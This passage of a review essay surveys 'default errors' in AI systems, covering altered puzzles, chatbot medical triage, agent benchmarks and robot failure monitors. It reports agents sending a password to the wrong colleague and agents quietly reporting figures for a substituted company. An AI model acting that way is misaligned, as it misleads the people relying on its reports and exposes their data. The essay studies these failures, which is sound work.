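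One of the original puzzles concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can they all end up the same color? Each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero together, so their difference must be a multiple of 3 from the start. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 such meetings all the chameleons are maroon.

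All ten models did better on the hard originals than on the trivial versions. Scores fell from 75.3 to 19.6 percent for GPT-4o and from 87.6 to 74.2 percent for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

For the control, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting but the same logic. In one, the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs, two of which had equal numbers of fans. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the nine models on this subset.

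| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better after the rewording, by 5 to 19 percentage points, so the resemblance to the original causes some of the errors, but not all of them. GPT-4o got 67 percent of the unpuzzles wrong, and still got 48 percent wrong once they no longer looked like the originals.

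The written solutions suggest a larger role for memory. Human annotators checked them for assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. In 22 of its 97 solutions, o1 wrongly gave almost exactly the original's solution, more than half of its roughly 39 errors. The two measures may differ because a reworded puzzle keeps the original's structure, so a model can still recognize it. But a model may also fall back on the old solution because it can't solve the new problem, in which case memory isn't the main cause of the failure.

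Avena and colleagues found that rewording can also hurt performance, which fell by more than 20 percent on average when they disguised classic probability paradoxes. The disguised problems generally kept the logic of the originals, so a model that recognized one could still use the familiar solution. An exception was the sheep version of Monty Hall, in which the familiar answer is wrong. This result and the unpuzzle results both fit the explanation that familiar wording makes a model more likely to give the familiar answer, whether or not it is right.

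### Errors that are not clearly defaults

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants go clockwise and can't collide, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4.

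Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, human graders gave o3 59.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 percent and GPT-4o 29.5 percent. They attribute most of the errors to phantom recall, where a model confidently repeats a memorized solution or argument that no longer fits, and over-elaboration, where it adds needless complications to a simple question. When a small Qwen model was wrong, it had written 51 steps on average, and in one case 179. A wrong answer reached after so many steps isn't necessarily the familiar one. The detailed error analysis classifies faulty reasoning steps, so it can't show what share of the final answers would have been right for the original puzzle.

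Some of the answer keys are also debatable. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The heat rules out the familiar answer, that the river is frozen, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. A dog in a covered boat would stay dry too, but the graders accepted only answers with the same meaning as the key. The researchers reduced this problem by rewriting 43 of the more open questions to limit the possible answers. Models given the rewritten dog puzzle had to say whether a frozen river or a bald dog was the more likely explanation.

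The ant puzzle has a different weakness. It states that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which is odd because a choice with one option isn't random. One model explicitly interpreted this to mean that they pick a direction at random. It gave the familiar answer after treating the unusual wording as a mistake.

Instructions can reduce the errors somewhat. When five open models were told to read the problem twice, not to use memorized solutions and to check that they had answered the actual question, their accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The best of the five still solved only 56.4 percent of the altered puzzles.

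### Defaults from everyday situations

Policies in use rarely meet altered versions of a famous text. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains questions in which the misleading answer comes from ordinary experience instead. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. Walking is usually sensible over such a short distance, but here the person has to drive in order to return the car.

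The benchmark has 100 questions in 20 categories. Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest, and eight models averaged 40 percent accuracy on them. GPT-4o got none of them right, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73 percent. The wrong answers are plausibly default errors, but when a question has only two options, any wrong answer has to be the default one. Other categories, such as confusing double negatives, don't test for defaults. Tang also didn't test people for comparison, although the questions are meant to be very easy for them.

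Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest overall, at 80.3 percent. When Tang translated the questions into Chinese, average accuracy fell only from 66.6 to 64.0 percent, so the errors don't depend on particular English phrases. Memorized wording is therefore a less likely explanation here than in the riddle study.

### Preferred answers that are not memorized

A model can also have a strong default unrelated to a remembered answer. Hou and Tang's models strongly preferred one of several correct answers. Hou and Tang made some of their puzzles by removing clues from public puzzles with a single solution until two to four solutions were valid. The original solution was still correct, so a model that had memorized it could have kept giving it.

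The models showed little preference for the original solution, however. When the researchers presented the puzzles in random order, three models gave that solution 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points more often than predicted by a forecast that ignored it. These differences were within the margins of error, which were about 5 points either way.

The order of the information had a much larger effect. Models often acted as if they tried the possible values in the order listed and stopped at the first arrangement that worked. Reversing the lists made models 30 to 52 percentage points more likely to give the first working arrangement in the new order. In scheduling problems, five of six models favored the earliest possible meeting time.

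This doesn't contradict the riddle study. The riddles are famous and several models could recite them, whereas nobody knows whether these models had seen the logic puzzles in training. The puzzles' original solutions also remained valid, so giving one would not have been an error. But the result shows that researchers can't infer memorization from a model repeating the same answer. They need a test such as asking the model to complete the original text.

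### Newer models and longer reasoning

Many of these failures are becoming less common. On *BrainBench*, GPT-4o scored 39.7 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 70.7 percent. In Malek and colleagues' tests, newer models and those that reason at length generally did better on the unpuzzles. On the subset of 64, o3 did slightly better on the trivial versions than on the originals. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved.

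Newer models do not always do better when they answer quickly. In the riddle study, GPT-5.4 scored 43.3 percent on the lookalikes, slightly below the older GPT-4.1 at 46.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that had memorized fewer of the riddles.

o3 and GPT-4o are different models, so it is hard to separate the benefit of reasoning from other improvements. Tang compared the same models with and without extended thinking and found gains of only about 3 points. Thinking helped in some categories and hurt in others. GPT-5.4, for example, lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, but each category has only five questions. The published totals imply three answers per question, so the loss was 4 answers out of 15.

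*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, is the best guide to the level that models have reached by late 2026. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try.

The questions come in families of four close variants. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Occasional random slips could produce a drop of this size. If each answer has a 97 percent chance of being right, four independent answers are all right only about 89 percent of the time. Inconsistent answers therefore don't show that the models defaulted to a familiar answer on some variants.

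Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Misreading a picture usually isn't a default error, but it can be. Fascendini and colleagues cite work by Ullman, who showed models pictures that resembled well-known optical illusions but contained none. In one, two lines differed in length, but models said the difference was an illusion.

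*Humanity's First Exam* shows that the best models now rarely fail at simple tasks on a single try. But Kelly and colleagues chose questions because they were simple, relatable and surprising to fail, not because they had a familiar wrong answer. A model could therefore score well and still be weak on altered puzzles. Running the late-2026 models on the riddle lookalikes would test this more directly.

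### Familiar wording and the cost of being wrong

The experiments with riddles and unpuzzles are good evidence that language models make default errors. They compare matched questions and leave room for other mistakes, and the rewording control shows that resemblance to a famous puzzle itself lowers accuracy. They don't show how often default errors happen in normal use, because the researchers looked for famous puzzles and edited them to make the usual answer wrong.

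Altered questions also provide little evidence that the pull toward the default grows as a case becomes more atypical. The pull seems strongest when the question is almost identical to the original, and it seems to weaken as the wording changes more. A puzzle unlike anything in the training data may be difficult, but the model has no famous answer to repeat. A routine request with a small change might therefore be more likely to get a default answer than an obviously strange request.

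Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models are making a reasonable statistical inference, since text that looks like a riddle nearly always needs a riddle's answer. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick answer. Both points seem right. Someone who types a famous puzzle with one detail changed may well have mistyped it, and the usual answer may then be the most helpful.

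Whether it is sensible to act on the likelier reading depends on what happens if that reading is wrong, as in the earlier example of a dark shape on the road. In these tests, a wrong answer has no consequences. Some of the puzzles mention danger, such as a prisoner who will be hanged for telling a lie, but the danger is part of the story and the original puzzle usually contains it too. We therefore can't tell from accuracy on puzzles whether a model that answers carelessly here would be more careful with a real request. *Humanity's First Exam* notes that people need high confidence in a model's reliability before they can use it for critical tasks.

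A test of whether stakes affect the model's answers would keep the altered detail the same and vary the consequences of the answer. It would also let the model ask whether the user meant the change. A model that asks when a mistake would be serious, and otherwise gives the usual answer, could do badly on the puzzles and still be safe to rely on.

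## Language models in medical emergencies and unexpected agent tasks

People ask chatbots whether their symptoms can wait until morning. Deciding how urgently someone needs care is called triage. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triage means recommending more. If a model responds to an emergency with advice meant for a routine complaint, it makes a default error, and the person could die.

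### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days and published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in Nature Medicine in February. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They presented each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone had commented on the symptoms, for example a friend who said it was nothing serious.

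ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided the correct answers, accepting one level for 30 "clear" vignettes and two adjacent levels for 30 "edge" vignettes.

Four of the clear vignettes were emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged them in 33 of 64 responses (52 percent), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

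In the edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a comment from someone else and in 8 of 240 without one. The paper's abstract attributes this to family or friends playing down symptoms, but some of the comments were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear cases, which included the four emergencies, the comments had no significant effect. The study therefore gives little evidence that reassurance from a friend can stop ChatGPT Health from recognizing a clear emergency.

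### Two scenarios behind the 52 percent

The four emergency vignettes came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Of the 33 misses, 28 were in asthma cases. ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 responses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of them in 128 responses. Pooling all six scenarios gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17 percent. Neither this figure nor the 52 percent for the other two scenarios is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend heavily on which few scenarios the researchers chose.

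The man in the asthma vignette had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health noted an early sign that he wasn't ventilating well but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Several responses called the attack moderate. If a doctor's visit within a day or two is right for a moderate attack, recommending one here was a default error. But the study did not include an otherwise identical vignette with a milder attack, and because the correct answer was the most urgent level, any mistake had to be under-triage.

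Another failure, in showing a banner with a crisis line, looks more erratic. One vignette described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only his symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 when the vignette also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on his risk. Only 4 of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did.

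### Repeating the test with other answer formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt, which forbids clarifying questions and requires one of the four levels, and also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then assigned each free answer to a level. The table shows how often the six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

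| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | A single letter | 20.8% |

With the original prompt, all the misses were on the asthma vignette without test results. The 16.7 percent isn't directly comparable with the 52 percent for ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only one of the 16 conditions. In that condition, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies. Its accuracy across all 60 vignettes was 80.0 percent, close to the six models' 81.8 percent.

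The 50 percent figure understates the urgency of the free-text answers. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically named the condition and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scoring counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the vignettes, 60 percent of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A real patient could reply with this information, but the test ended after one message.

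The answer format can also cause missed emergencies. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma vignette, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in only 0 to 6 of 25 answers when they had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored, because each format produces a new response.

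They also question whether the asthma vignette is an emergency. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree with the original study that only the emergency department was acceptable. One physician's opinion doesn't overrule the three who set the levels, but excluding asthma lowers ChatGPT Health's 52 percent to 16 percent.

### Whether answers drift toward the middle

ChatGPT Health made triage errors more often at both ends of the urgency scale than in the middle. It recommended too much care in 65 percent of responses where home care was right, but erred in only 7 percent where the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks. Complacency could explain the under-triage of emergencies but not the over-triage of minor complaints, because a complacent system would correctly tell those patients to stay at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues see a bias toward the middle, possibly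 because the training data contain too few cases at the extremes.

Random slips don't explain why ChatGPT Health made most of its errors at the two ends of the scale. Errors there can only go toward the middle, but random slips would produce fewer errors at the ends than in the middle. Suppose every answer had a 20 percent chance of slipping one level up and a 20 percent chance of slipping one level down, wherever such a level exists. The two end levels would then have error rates of 20 percent, and the two middle levels 40 percent.

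However, caution about missing information may explain much of the over-triage in home-care cases. Of the 83 over-triaged responses in these cases, 61 were to vignettes without test results. For a sore throat without test results, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, partly to test for strep. It did so in none of the 16 responses to the version that included a negative test.

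If language models generally tend to choose the middle triage levels, other chatbots should show the same pattern. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 psychiatric vignettes, divided evenly among four similar levels. These are the percentages of correct answers in the two studies, counting only the clear cases for ChatGPT Health.

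| Right level | ChatGPT Health | 15 chatbots, psychiatry |
|---|---|---|
| Home or routine care | 35.2 | 46.2 |
| Doctor within weeks (psychiatry: one week) | 93.0 | 19.6 |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9 | 52.4 |
| Immediate care | 48.4 | 94.4 |

The chatbots missed only 23 of 415 emergencies, and 763 of their 786 errors overstated the urgency, so language models do not always err toward the middle of the scale. Language models wrote both the vignettes and the patients' messages, which may have made emergencies easier to recognize than in real life. The chatbots still recognized 96.2 percent of emergencies when they were not told that the task was psychiatric triage.

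Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly ranked the cases correctly by urgency but differed in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies also more often overstated urgency. A low threshold for alarm makes sense when a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit.

In the emergencies they missed, the chatbots often recognized severe deterioration but recommended less urgent care because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. The explanation for the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences similarly discounted an emergency because it lacked a familiar sign of one. These explanations may not describe what caused the answers, since a driving model's written reasoning often had little effect on its path.

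### Urology and other specialties

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on 50 vignettes in Chinese. Each of ten conditions appeared in both emergency and milder forms, so identifying the condition was not enough to determine the urgency. Some vignettes also contained misleading cues, such as a patient playing down the symptoms. The models gave open-ended answers, and two urologists classified the advice.

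Four of the six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, recommended emergency care in all 75 responses to emergencies. Kimi 3.0 missed 1 of 75 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 5. Each model also recommended something other than emergency care in at least 96 percent of the milder cases, so they were not simply sending everyone to the emergency department. The models had more trouble choosing between an outpatient visit and staying at home.

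One of the cases Claude missed involved a 58-year-old with diabetes who had a slight fever, and numbness and swelling between the genitals and the anus. These symptoms can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a rare infection that destroys tissue quickly. Claude attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage, a common complication of diabetes, and recommended an ordinary appointment "today or tomorrow", with emergency care only if the patient got worse. The urologists judged that this advice could delay lifesaving surgery.

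This case shows that a model can mistake a rare disease for a common one, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would have to record which wrong diagnoses a model gives, because a low score on rare diseases could also come from mistaking one rare disease for another.

Results vary in other specialties. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* reports that three models recognized every case in the most urgent category. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent of high-risk cases and 3 percent of the others. The rates were 16 and 6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 22 and 9 percent for Grok 4.1. Part of the gap between high-risk and other cases is unavoidable, since cases at the top of the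 scale can hardly be over-triaged.

### A model told to act like a layperson

The highest rate of missed emergencies comes from a Japanese test of a small, older model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) combined symptom vignettes with invented personas and had the model choose from ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. In the urgent cases, 99.7 to 100 percent of its responses were under-triaged, depending on the prompt and settings. It most often recommended self-care for a sudden severe headache, a swollen face with throat discomfort, or bleeding that wouldn't stop.

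The model made no serious triage errors in the milder cases, but the scoring made this easy. Any action from resting to a clinic visit counted as acceptable, so a system that always answered "self-care" would have passed every mild case and failed every urgent one. The model often said to act immediately even when it recommended self-care, so the urgency of the symptoms affected part of its answer but not its main recommendation.

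The prompt told the model to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice. This apparent extreme default error may therefore have been a prediction of what an ordinary person would do rather than a recommendation of what that person should do. So we can't tell from Harada's result how often the same model would miss emergencies when a patient simply asked for advice.

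The test shows that a model can be consistent and still unsafe. Repeated answers to the same urgent case matched the most common answer about 91 percent of the time at a temperature of zero, compared with 44 percent at a temperature of one, but the model was more consistent because it repeated the same unsafe advice more often.

### Records from 39,375 emergency patients

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' triage decisions with physicians' decisions for 39,375 visits to a Greek hospital. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and assigned one of five urgency levels. They chose the same level as the physician in 34 to 59 percent of cases. Each model, on average, rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

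That average doesn't rule out missed emergencies. If a model rates nine mild cases one level too high and one critical case two levels too low, its average error is still 0.7 levels toward greater urgency.

The models also had to choose a department. Two of the options, the shock room for critical patients and the fast track for minor complaints, depended on severity. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at choosing departments, did poorly on both and sent many of these patients to internal medicine. A pull toward the typical choice would send both the most and least serious cases to an ordinary department. But most of the other departments correspond to a part of the body or a type of patient, and the model may have sorted patients that way instead. Nedos and colleagues add that the records sometimes lacked the signs that show how ill a patient is.

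The models also differed in which patients they recommended admitting to the hospital. GPT-5 in its quick-answer mode recommended admitting fewer than 25 percent of the patients whom the physicians admitted. Qwen 3, given the same patients, recommended admitting about 79 percent of that group, but also about 43 percent of those the physicians sent home. The default toward admitting patients or sending them home therefore depends on the model as well as the case.

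### Agents that assume the last step worked

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a database, usually over many steps. Agents meet unusual situations when a tool fails, a page doesn't load or the requested item doesn't exist. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such situations in *MIRAGE-Bench*, a test of what they call hallucinated actions, which conflict with the agent's instructions, its own history or what it can currently observe.

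One of their settings is an unexpected change, or lack of change, after an action. In one example, an agent has to send several colleagues their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and Mike's chat stays on the screen. The agent continues as if the click had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. This is a default error, because sending the message would have been right if Mark's chat had opened as usual.

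To make such moments repeatable, the researchers saved the agent's instructions, history and current screen from just before the decision, then asked different models for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, classified each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated actions in three settings.

| Model | Unexpected change | Impossible goal | Pop-up |
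|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5 | 45.7 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9 | 41.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4 | 65.0 | 1.0 |

When given an impossible goal, such as filling in a field that isn't on the page, a model might click a button that doesn't exist. Most models handled pop-ups well, perhaps because the right response to an advertisement or survey is to continue the task. Continuing causes problems, however, when a click has failed.

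Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on conversation encourages models to fill gaps with plausible guesses. Some of these guesses are not default errors. For example, when a coworker asked an agent something it couldn't know, the agent made up an answer of one to two weeks, which would not clearly have been right even in a typical version of the situation.

The percentages don't measure how often agents fail in normal use, because the researchers selected moments when hallucination was likely. They also did not run matched versions in which the click succeeded. The judge agreed with human ratings in only about 76 percent of a sample of 160 cases. Newer models may do better.

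### Plausible substitutes for missing data

In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 complete records of agents at work, 30 for each of three models on each of ten office tasks. In one task, the models answered questions about companies in a database, and the correct answer was zero if the company wasn't there. DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three models, sometimes found that the company was missing and then reported figures for one with a similar name. In other cases it dropped the company from the query and gave a count that covered all companies.

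The model noticed what was unusual and often mentioned the substitution in its reasoning. It still gave a figure from the database, the kind of answer that would have been right if the company had existed. Roig attributes this to training that rewards helpfulness.

An explicit instruction to examine the database's structure first and to answer zero if a company was missing raised the success rate from 52.9 to 87.5 percent over eight runs of 30 trials. The model also failed for other reasons, such as guessing the codes for regions, so the gain doesn't show how many of the errors had been substitutions.

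Granite 4 Small, a smaller model, tended to assume that tables had typical names. It routinely queried "orders" before checking which tables existed, although the real table was called "enterprise_orders". This often did no lasting harm, because the database returned an error and the model could look up the right name. But a query about the wrong company returns a normal-looking number, so the agent gets no sign that it should reconsider.

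When asked for orders above an amount such as 24,734, the same model sometimes compared that figure with the order numbers instead of the order amounts. Roig suggests that database examples in training data seldom use such uneven sums of money. If so, the model mistook an unusual amount for the more familiar order number it resembled.

### Emergencies during routine tasks

There is much less evidence on what an agent does when a routine task runs into an emergency or a step that it can't undo. The closest example is the password misdirected to Mike, since that disclosure can't be undone, but *MIRAGE-Bench* doesn't report irreversible actions separately. Roig's agents worked with invented data, so a wrong total harmed no one. Neither study varied the stakes while keeping the rest of the task the same.

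Researchers could test an agent by asking it to delete old backups in two versions of the same task, one where every folder is a duplicate and one where a folder holds the only copy of a hospital's current patient records. They would record whether the agent deleted that folder, stopped, or alerted someone, and how often it stopped when every folder was a duplicate.

The triage results can't replace such a test. A person who describes symptoms and asks how soon to see a doctor has already raised the question of urgency, and many of the prompts list emergency care as a possible answer. An agent told to delete old backups has to detect for itself that something is wrong, and its instructions may not mention stopping as an option.

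## Abstaining, asking for help and stopping

Abstention means declining to act on one's own prediction, by stopping, deferring or asking for help. To avoid deleting the folder with a hospital's only patient records, an agent has to notice that the folder is unusual, decide that deleting it is too risky, and have a safer option, such as leaving it alone and asking. A car approaching a mattress needs the same three abilities, and any one of them can fail on its own. The car might detect the mattress but keep driving because its threshold for braking is too high. Or it might correctly decide not to continue, but stop where a stationary car is dangerous.

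### How sure a policy should be before it acts

In the image task where networks trained to predict rewards abstained by default, a right answer earned +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so answering is better on average than abstaining only if p exceeds 80 percent.

Stopping on the road usually carries a penalty. If the penalty is c, the policy should act whenever 5p − 4 > −c, which means p > (4 − c)/5. With c = 2 the threshold falls to 40 percent, and with c = 4 the policy should practically never stop.

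Asking for help changes the threshold again, and the new threshold depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose a car is already at an intersection and can't give up, a human always knows the right action, and waiting for the answer reduces the payoff by h. Asking then gives a payoff of 1 − h, so the car should act alone only if p > 1 − h/5. With a short wait and h = 0.25, it should ask unless it is more than 95 percent sure. With a longer wait and h = 1.5, it should ask only when it is less than 70 percent sure.

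All these rules depend on p, which the policy doesn't know. Most detectors replace it with something easier to measure.

### Distance from the training data

One substitute is how much the current scene differs from the training scenes. The lookup policy that He and colleagues built for grasping a cup flags a scene if even the most similar stored observation falls below a similarity threshold, and the robot then switches to a safe fallback. In their seven distraction tests, when the policy used only the camera images, a threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven scenes and 0.75 flagged two.

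Neither setting separates scenes that are merely unusual from scenes where a policy fails. The diffusion policy had chosen the right demonstration in both scenes flagged at 0.75. The detector did not flag the two scenes where the diffusion policy had chosen the wrong one, although the lookup policy retrieved the right movement in both.

*SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) is older work with the same basic design. It trains a network to remove noise from states in the demonstrations. The network does this badly for unfamiliar states, so a large error suggests that a state is unfamiliar. The robot predicts the states it is about to reach and stops if the average error is too high.

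Detectors that flag observations far from the training data can raise many false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested one that measures how far an observation lies from clusters of training observations. Across five robot tasks, it wrongly flagged 76 percent of the successful runs. The researchers had changed the sizes and positions of objects in some runs, and the policies often coped with changes that the detector flagged.

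### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several models on the same data and have the system abstain when their answers disagree. The models should agree where the data determine the answer, but random differences between them may lead to different answers elsewhere. The two driving policies that differed only in their random seed, one prone to collisions and the other to needless stops, would probably have disagreed in some of the scenes that mattered.

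But models can also share a default. The five robot models kept reaching for a swapped object's old position, so a system comparing them would have found near-perfect agreement on the wrong place.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar weakness in a method that asks one language model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and uses the share of runs that chose an option as that option's probability. In some scenarios no run chose the correct option, so it got a probability of zero. The method also takes 20 times as much computation as asking once.

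### Monitors that predict a robot's failure

Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, combines a measure of unfamiliar observations with a measure of uncertain actions. To measure how unfamiliar an observation is, it uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The difference between their outputs is small on familiar observations and larger on unfamiliar ones.

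FIPER samples many possible action sequences from the policy and measures their entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups. Variance would be misleading here because it would be high for an arm that can pass an obstacle on either side, even if the samples for each side were close together.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their limits. The researchers set the limits from 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. They compared two kinds of limit, one set separately for each moment of a run and the other a band that a chosen share of successful runs stays under throughout.

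| Alarm when | Type of limit | Failures flagged | Successes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Each moment | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores are high | Whole run | 72% | 84% |
| Either score is high | Each moment | 100% | 5% |
| Either score is high | Whole run | 98% | 18% |

When FIPER uses the whole-run band, the chance of a false alarm on a successful run in familiar conditions is guaranteed to stay below a chosen level. This guarantee doesn't cover the version that flagged 91 percent of failures. No version has a guarantee for missed failures, because that would require examples of failures, which FIPER is designed to work without.

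These error rates become a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 fail. The monitor, which flags 91 percent of failures and correctly passes 65 percent of successes, would flag about 9 of the failures and about 347 of the 990 successes. Only about one alarm in 39 would come from a run that failed, and people who have to answer these alarms may soon stop taking them seriously.

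Monitors can also perform poorly when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing monitor that turns a vision-language-action model's internal activity into a risk score at every step. The tests used a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With the model π0, the monitor's F1 averaged 0.41 over nine sensitivity settings. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

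The researchers then added deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions to the data they used to train the monitor and set its threshold. This raised the score to 0.54, still well below the trivial rule's. With π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the trivial rule's 0.77.

### Conformal prediction and robots that ask

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. It starts with a calibration set, a collection of N cases whose correct answers are known. For each case, one computes

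κ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the correct answer),

which is high when the model gave the correct answer little credit. Let ε be the error rate one is willing to accept. The cutoff q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. In a new case, the method keeps every answer in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 10 percent, q is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the method keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the method keeps the correct answer.

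Ren and colleagues use this method in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. If exactly one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, both pass a threshold of 0.3, so the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

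For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the step where the model is least confident in the correct choice. They tested this on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The arm completed 74 percent of the tasks, against a target of 75 percent. It asked for help in 92 percent of trials and 58 percent of steps. Without help, it completed 38 percent of the tasks.

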